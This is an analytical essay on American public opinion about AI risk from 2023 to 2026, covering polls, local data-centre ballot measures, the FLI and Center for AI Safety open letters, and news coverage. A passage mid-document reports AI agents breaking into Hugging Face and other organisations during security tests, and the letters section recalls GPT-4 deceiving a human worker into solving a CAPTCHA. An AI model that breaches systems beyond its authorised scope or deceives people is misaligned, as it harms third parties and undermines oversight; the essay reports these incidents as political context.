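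An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which was easy to agree with because nobody had to say what they would give up for it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind.

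The table includes the exit poll that NBC News published after the midterms of 3 November 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the poll in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | Result | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov (campaigner) | September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | 63% want regulation to prevent superintelligence | Policy |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2025 | 4,446 adults, online | 58% say AI could risk the future of humankind | Worry |
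| Future of Life Institute (campaigner) | Published October 2025 | Americans; no number in the release | 64% want no superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | Policy |
| Politico | September 2026 | Americans | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity; 48% favour a pause | Worry; policy |
| Bryson Gillette | September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose building superintelligent AI | Policy |
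| Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters, online | 62% say AI could risk the future of humankind | Worry |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Worry |
| Pew | October 2026 | Registered voters | 44% call AI very important to their vote | Vote |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | 56% call data centres a crucial or major factor | Vote |

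### Did worry grow between 2025 and 2026?

The two Reuters/Ipsos polls come closest to a before-and-after test. They used the same method and about the same sample size, and AI became a campaign issue in the fourteen months between them.

Reuters compared voters in both polls and found the share "roughly the same" in both years. The published figures rise from 58% to 62%, but the first covers everyone in the sample and the second covers only registered voters. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* reports the 58% alongside 20% who disagreed. If both figures covered the same group, the four-point rise would look real, because the margin of error for a difference between two such polls is about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²). This calculation uses the two-point margin Reuters reports for the second poll, and the first must have had much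 the same.

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure (Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023)). The later question was worded slightly differently, but the share had apparently reached about 60% within six months of ChatGPT's release and was still there more than three years later.

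People may still have become more worried, because the questions were about what AI "could" do, and someone who raises their estimate of disaster from 5% to 40% can answer yes both times. The total may also have stayed level while the people who made it up changed. In 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two polls' questions are too different to show the size of the shift, but it is quite possible that Republicans became calmer, perhaps following their president, while Democrats became more alarmed.

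Other opinions about AI changed in these months. Reuters and Ipsos found that opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. In AP's polling, the share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026. Polls could therefore detect changes of ordinary size, but they found almost no change in opinion about the survival of humanity.

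There is no equally good test of whether AI's political importance grew. Pew compared its 2026 list with answers from 2022 for issues such as the economy and immigration, but no pollster seems to have asked earlier how important AI was to people's votes. Christian Britschgi argued in Reason that 3% of voters naming data centres as the top issue was a big increase on 2024, when nobody would have done so. He is probably right, but the 2024 figure was a guess. Politicians provide better evidence, because they have a strong incentive to notice what affects votes. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres.

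AI very probably became a more important political issue, while the share of people who feared for humanity stayed about the same after 2023.

### What the timing of events can show

New products plausibly caused the original worry. The May 2023 poll came less than six months after ChatGPT's release and two months after GPT-4's. But without a poll from before ChatGPT, we can't tell how many of the 61% were already worried. New products are a weaker explanation for the politics of 2026, because companies kept releasing more capable models between 2023 and 2025 and the share of people who feared for humanity's future did not rise.

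Fear for jobs was also widespread before the campaign. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In October 2026, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of illegal immigration (60%) or foreign competition (74%). Job fears may have grown between the two polls, but the 13-point difference is not enough to show it, because "a threat to workers" is a milder statement than permanent unemployment for too many people, and more people would have agreed with it in 2025 too.

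Concern about the costs of data centres fits the timing of the political change better. Voters were already objecting to them in state elections in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a September poll in which only 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. The issue did not yet divide the parties, though some observers predicted that it would in 2026. Good Morning America (2025) reported that about 6 in 10 voters in New Jersey's election for governor called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, and that these voters split roughly evenly between the two candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin date the Democrats' embrace of the issue to the same period, about a year before the midterms.

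The incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, came later. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

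Political scientists would call these incidents possible focusing events, meaning sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Opposition to data centres began at least eight months earlier, so the incidents cannot have started it. Reuters and Ipsos found that about the same share of voters feared for humankind in October as a year before the incidents, so they had no visible effect on that share by then. They may have made worried people more worried, or raised the share briefly in July and August. To find out, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June and again in August.

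In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. This seems to be an effect of the incidents, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Company heads were also calling for a slowdown by then, so a poll taken that month could not separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings. The response of officials is easier to trace. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) connects the agents' breaches with the attention the firm expects Congress to give cybersecurity, and lists several bills on agents that hack. On this evidence, the incidents did more to draw legislators' attention to the issue than to alarm the public.

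### Data centres at the ballot box

Midterm voters had their most direct say on AI in 41 local measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Most proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The side opposed to data centres won all but one by Nazzaro and Frazin's count, and all but two by Reason's. These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they had consequences, but people in the places that held them were probably already angry about data centres.

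In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. In exit polls that SSRS conducted for a group of large media organisations, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor (Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*, 2026). CBS News (2026) gives about the same figure for government corruption. Both figures are well above the combined 56% for data centres. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. In a separate AP survey of about 80,000 voters, most named one of these two as the top issue facing the country (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

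There is also some evidence that campaigning on data centres did not help. Britschgi, who thinks the issue mattered a great deal, reports that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. He suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it hard to gain an advantage from the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, called the attempt to declare a data-centre election "wish-casting" and described the result as a verdict on Trump and his economy. However, Climate Power, an environmental campaign group with a strong interest in showing that the issue helped Democrats, commissioned an exit poll and announced a 21-point Democratic advantage on it among voters in closely fought areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

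Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, concluded from the NBC figure that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That would be a lot to conclude from one poll question, and reports describe the question differently. Reason writes of "AI data centers", which would make the question only about the facilities. Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues write of "AI and data centers", which would also cover other concerns about AI, such as a parent's worry about chatbots at school. Neither version mentions superintelligence.

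People's reasons for opposing data centres also have little to do with superintelligence. Earlier in 2026, CBS pollsters found that people were worried about the environment and local resources, and Britschgi names electricity prices as the main concern. Elon Musk wrote after the election that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing". Moving them there would remove the noise and the strain on local power supplies, but AI companies could still build more capable models. Conversely, a voter who is terrified of superintelligence but lives nowhere near a data centre might reasonably have called data centres a minor factor.

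Views on AI and views on data centres are connected, but loosely. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, said that data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as for rising energy prices. Party loyalty may explain part of the connection, since Democrats were more hostile to both. The harm voters had in mind could have been anything from unemployment to extinction.

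The case that Americans want to stop superintelligence therefore rests on the policy polls, which found majorities of 58% to 64%. Those polls don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

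## Open letters

If people express their worry about superintelligence only in polls, it puts little pressure on politicians. Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners tried to change this with open letters, which people publish under their own names to ask someone for something, usually so that everyone else can see who is asking. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter in March 2023, only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so FLI could have written to them privately if it had only wanted their attention.

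An open letter gets its force mainly from who signs it, whereas a petition relies mainly on how many people sign. A manifesto sets out its writers' own beliefs and plans. Experts who testify to a parliamentary committee speak at length and have to answer hostile questions, but people who sign an open letter don't have to answer questions about it.

Open letters and petitions do overlap. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) describes the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* as a petition, with some justification, because anyone can sign it online. In July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but FLI's own list of its letters has shown 134,015. Totals like these are too unreliable to show how much support a letter has, and the well-known names near the top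 matter more.

### How a letter can raise salience

An open letter can make people give an issue more weight without telling them anything new about it. Organisers keep the text short because every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. They look for signatories who are hard to dismiss. A minister can easily ignore an unknown campaigner, but one who ignores Geoffrey Hinton has to claim to understand AI better than he does. Signatories from opposing political camps make it harder to call the letter partisan. Organisers also need to give journalists a reason to cover the letter that day, such as a new product or a surprising pair of signatories.

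Publishing an open letter shows worried people that others share their worry. Suppose each of a hundred researchers is privately alarmed about AI and would say so in public if at least twenty others did. Nobody speaks first, and each takes the silence to mean that their colleagues are calm. If an organiser collects 21 names in private and publishes them together, each signatory is joined by twenty others, and the remaining 79 can now speak too, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

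The letters make experts' worry common knowledge, meaning that people know many experts are worried and know that everyone else knows it too. In its preamble to the 2025 Statement, FLI says the Statement aims to create common knowledge. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Max Tegmark of FLI said that before the 2023 letter there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety", but people kept quiet for fear of being called Luddite scaremongers.

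### The call for a six-month pause, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but not to stop AI research in general. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and liability for harm.

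Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it made the news on 29 March, which Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives as the day Bengio signed. Someone had shared the text on social media before FLI was ready, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

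By the end of the month, FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the real signatories. The best known were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Andrew Yang. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, nor did Hinton. Bill Gates declined, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that six months was far too short and that the pause should be indefinite.

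No laboratory paused. In *The Pause Letter*, written for FLI on the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) concluded that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk founded an AI company in 2023. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", so it could have met the letter's central demand for a while without changing its plans.

### What the signatories wanted

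For *Why They're Worried*, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected to MIT. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

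Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe anybody who signed actually expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

The letter's signatories wanted different groups to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach governments. He said a thousand signatures would make no difference, but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since each might fear losing ground if it slowed down alone. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models more reliable, said he would be happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

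Most did not fear the apocalypse described in the letter either. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. Exceptions included the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. All of them thought the free market alone could not be trusted with AI.

The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that the letter had attracted enormous attention and that no laboratory would pause. Some interviewees may have forgotten how much they had hoped for in March.

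The same doubt applies to Tegmark, who told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing one. At the end of March, FLI had written that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. The two statements are compatible, since a person can hope for something without expecting it, but an aim described after the event deserves less weight than one published at the time.

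Even so, the interviews are good evidence that the number of signatures, listed as 31,810 on FLI's page, overstates how many people believed in the letter's demand. An unknown but probably large share of signatories wanted slower development, more regulation or simply a public argument.

### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a signed statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. The pause letter was about 600 words long, which left more for people such as Vardi to disagree with.

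Several people who had not signed the March letter signed the one-sentence statement, including Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Gates. More than a hundred professors of AI also signed, among them Bengio and Russell. Musk did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The statement contained no demands, so the company heads could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and carry on training models. Some critics suspected they were hoping for rules that would favour them.

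Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. Two leaders later quoted it in major speeches. One was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which had drafted the EU's AI Act. On 13 September 2023, she read it to the European Parliament and described it as a warning from hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*).

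Sunak quoted the statement on 26 October 2023, six days before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began by describing himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. According to the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he then listed weapons, terrorism and fraud before reaching the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control through the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He quoted the statement to support that last point. Quoting hundreds of experts makes it much easier for a head of government to talk about human extinction without sounding like a crank.

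### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement is 30 words long, nearly as short as the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that its 2023 letter was meant to establish a consensus about risk, and FLI's 2023 letter to demand a specific policy on a clear timetable. The center said the new statement combined a broad consensus with a call for action.

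Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again. FLI also recruited people with little in common politically, such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Others included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan (Hardin). The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed in 2023, do not appear on the published lists of prominent signatories.

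Journalists worldwide covered the launch and mostly emphasized the famous names. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), for example, named the prince first.

Just over ten months later, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His office had quoted the Statement's demand in a draft bill that March. His September announcement referred to a more recent event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

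| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date and organiser** | March 2023, FLI | May 2023, Center for AI Safety | October 2025, FLI |
| **Demand** | All laboratories stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months; otherwise governments impose a moratorium | None; the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" | No development of superintelligence before "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" |
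| **Signed** | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak, Harari | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Gates | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Bannon, Rice, Mullen, Prince Harry |
| **Did not sign** | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Gates | Musk, LeCun | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| **Reception** | Enormous coverage; complaints that it was vague, exaggerated or too weak | Leaders respond within days; critics suspect the companies' motives | Worldwide coverage; White House advisers object |
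| **Within a year** | No laboratory pauses; Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit | Von der Leyen and Sunak quote it | Sanders quotes the demand in a draft bill, then introduces a ban |

A month before the Statement, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system should ever do or be used for. They left governments to decide what to prohibit, but the deadline makes their demand easier to check than FLI's.

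Employees of AI companies published their own letter in July 2026. Their views are particularly hard to dismiss because they know the systems from the inside and may be risking their careers.

### Did the letters cause the attention?

Tegmark thinks the pause letter made a great difference. He told Albergotti that the conversation "exploded into the public sphere" and that Senate hearings followed. A Senate subcommittee did hold a hearing on 16 May, seven weeks after the letter became news. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 about a week before it, so senators had good reason to call Altman, the company's chief executive, even without the letter. The letter may have had more influence on the choice of another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, but this is uncertain because he was already a prominent critic of the industry.

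FLI's 2015 letter had famous signatories too, but politicians largely ignored it, at a time when the public had no product like ChatGPT to try. FLI's October 2025 letter had its most varied list of signatories yet, but the share of Americans who feared for humanity's future was roughly the same a year later as shortly before its launch. This suggests that the 2023 letters owed much of their success to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that a letter alone does little to change public opinion. The comparison is rough, because the 2015 letter asked only for research, and polls about fear can miss a change in how important people consider the subject.

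There is much better evidence that the letters changed what officials said. Von der Leyen and Sunak repeated the extinction statement word for word. Within days of the pause letter's release, FLI wrote that UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, had used it to press member states to act faster on the agency's AI ethics principles. Signing the pause letter also did not prevent Ian Hogarth, a British investor, from later chairing the UK government's taskforce on advanced AI models.

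The letters' effect on policy is harder to establish. Aguirre listed three developments in the year after the pause letter: Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. The Commission had published its first draft of the Act almost two years before the letter, so FLI cannot have prompted that law, though it may have influenced later changes. The other two came after both 2023 letters, but also after GPT-4 and months of lobbying and news coverage. A leader who had already decided to act on AI would also have found the extinction statement convenient to quote.

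If the letters had this sort of influence, it was probably because they made an alarming subject respectable enough for officials to mention. The extinction statement seems to have done this better than the pause letter, perhaps because agreeing with it did not commit anyone to a policy.

*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a blog post, argues that the 2023 pause letter also did harm. The blogger declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed, and now thinks that being glad was a mistake. For years, the post says, opponents have used the letter "as a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, by assuming that they must have wanted a pause in 2023. The post also argues that the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed. This is one participant's impression, and nobody has measured any damage. But Semafor introduced the 2025 Statement by reminding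 readers that FLI had asked for a halt before and that Silicon Valley had not heeded it.

### Objections and replies

Many critics complain that the demands are too vague to carry out. In 2023 they asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that the computation used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This answer is workable, but they did not name a figure. FLI published more detailed policy recommendations three weeks after the letter. By September, it was asking for registration of large computing resources, audits of powerful systems, and licences that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe.

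Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, made a more serious version of the complaint about the 2025 Statement. He wrote that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that only some form of global coordination could stop companies from building superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that the body in charge would have dangerous power. He also did not see how existing safety research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

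The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they share a goal before working out the details. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban. Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to enforce. He added that the "until proven safe" condition worried him, and that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

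Alexander and Tegmark are right that a short statement of purpose can come before a plan, and researchers have since written a detailed report on how the prohibition might work in practice. Ball is right that the Statement leaves hard questions open. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a bare majority in a poll would count as strong public support. Even the signatories describe the demand differently. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text contains the word "prohibition".

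Celebrities have a legitimate place among the Statement's signatories, even if critics can object that a prince or an actor has no special knowledge of AI. The Statement's second condition is public support, and an actor's opinion on whether the public wants superintelligence is worth as much as a professor's. Some of the celebrities' comments, however, suggest that they had a different technology in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that by superintelligence the big companies mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads" (Hardin). An ordinary chatbot could do all of that, but FLI's definition of superintelligence is far more demanding, so Gordon-Levitt may have supported a ban that would not affect the products he dislikes.

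Critics of the pause letter also accused FLI of exaggerating what AI could already do. The letter describes current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and future ones as "ever more powerful digital minds". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, called this science fiction and thought it distracted from present problems. The first paper FLI cited as evidence of AI's risks was one she had co-written.

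FLI replied that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, and that although this view might be wrong, the consequences would be profound if it were right. Its other argument concerned existing systems. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also propose new chemical weapons, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could trick a human worker into solving an online test meant to keep machines out. These examples show that existing systems could be dangerous in the wrong hands or in unexpected ways. They are weaker support for the letter's suggestion that machines might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which rested on a forecast about systems not yet built.

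## News coverage and its effect on opinion

Few people read open letters. Most learn about them from the news, where they compete with other stories about AI. Journalists' choices about what to cover can affect which problems the public thinks about, but have less effect on what people conclude.

### Agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in a 1972 paper about the 1968 US presidential election. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and found that the voters' ranking closely matched the emphasis each issue received in the news available there. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compares the media's role in this theory to a headlamp, which lights up a subject but doesn't determine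 what people think of it.

Framing means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another, and persuasion means changing what somebody believes about it. Suppose a newspaper puts AI on its front page every day for a month. If more readers then call AI one of the country's main problems, the paper has set the agenda. If the stories are all about redundancies, and readers come to think of AI as a threat to jobs rather than to human survival, the paper has framed the issue. If a reader's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rises from 1% to 20%, the paper has persuaded them, though they may still rank AI well below the price of food.

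A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which caused the other, since journalists also cover what their audience already cares about. The political scientists Bennett and Iyengar argued in 2008 that Americans chose among so many outlets that the traditional media might have little power to set a common agenda. In Sweden, however, Shehata and Strömbäck found that issues with more coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time, according to a summary by Bruinsma and colleagues. They found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda.

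The effect of news coverage on opinion about AI is especially hard to separate from the effect of the events being covered. Coverage of chatbots and similar systems tends to jump when a company announces a breakthrough or politicians argue about rules. Journalists began writing about ChatGPT in the same week that the public could first try it, so either the coverage or the product itself could explain a rise in concern afterwards.

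### How much of the coverage was about extinction

The largest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, an index of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords about AI. After dropping corporate and technical blogs, outlets without a usable political rating and pages their software could not open, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported effects of AI and summarised every harm they mentioned, finding at least one in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand to build categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

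| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

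The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is just under 3% of all 42,853 articles on AI, including those that reported no harm. Seven times as many mentioned a societal risk. The existential category is wider than superintelligence, since it includes a loss of control that leads to cyber conflict or nuclear war.

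These figures are rough. GPT-4o's choices matched the human sorters' only moderately well, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. It put about 15% of the hand-sorted summaries in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of existential risk and content safety, but they could hardly explain the gap between existential risk and jobs or elections. The researchers also could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample leans towards free news sites. It also ends a year before the Statement on Superintelligence.

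Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%) and environmental harm much less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%). Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk most often, in about 9% of articles, and outlets in Africa mentioned it least often.

The same three researchers looked more closely at politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. They again used GDELT and GPT-4o over the same period, so the two studies are not independent. In this study they included existential risk under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that accounted for 20% of the American articles but also covers chatbots that are merely unreliable.

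The political comparison covered 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. Right-wing outlets wrote most about misuse of AI by malicious people, which appeared in 43% of their articles, while left-wing outlets wrote slightly more about economic and environmental harm than about misuse. Both sides worried about bias and misuse, but for different reasons. Right-wing outlets complained that the government or Silicon Valley would make AI "woke", and left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against black and other minority applicants. On safety, left-wing outlets tended to describe systems that work badly, while right-wing outlets wrote more about systems that might be capable enough to be dangerous, including ones that could wipe out humanity. This fits the greater alarm among Trump's voters in the 2023 poll, though right-wing readers may have been worried first and the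 outlets may have responded to their concerns.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the debate and opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Three readers with doctorates recorded a risk only if it was part of an article's main argument. They recorded no risk in 32 articles, short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition in 31, and long-term risks in 11 (15%). The long-term category includes hypothetical dangers short of extinction.

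In Sweden, pieces about short-term AI risk increased much faster after ChatGPT came out than pieces about long-term risk, according to a count by Bruinsma and colleagues. This suggests that Swedish coverage differed from the broader pattern they describe, in which much media attention since the pause letter has gone to fears of extinction. A handful of academics wrote nearly all of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces in the count and never raised a long-term risk. The sample is so small that the percentages mean little outside Sweden, but the authorship shows that a few people can keep a subject in the papers.

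This evidence suggests that newspaper readers between 2022 and 2024 read about the risk of extinction from AI fairly regularly, but much less often than about jobs, fakes and privacy. If Shehata and Strömbäck's result applies to AI, this amount of coverage probably made people think more about AI in general, but not much more about superintelligence.

### Two works for general readers in 2025

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027* online, giving the subject a longer treatment than a news story could. *AI 2027* forecast that companies would automate programming and then AI research itself, reaching superintelligence around the end of 2027. It has two endings. In one, companies keep racing and the machines kill everyone. In the other, companies slow down and a small group of people keeps control.

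Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers can't choose the goals of the systems they train, so a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue goals other than human welfare and would take the resources people need to live. They propose that all countries halt large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as those that predict protein shapes.

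*AI 2027* was free to read, so it has no sales figures. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller lists for hardcover non-fiction and for combined print and e-book non-fiction. This shows that many people bought the book within a few weeks, but not that they finished it or agreed with it.

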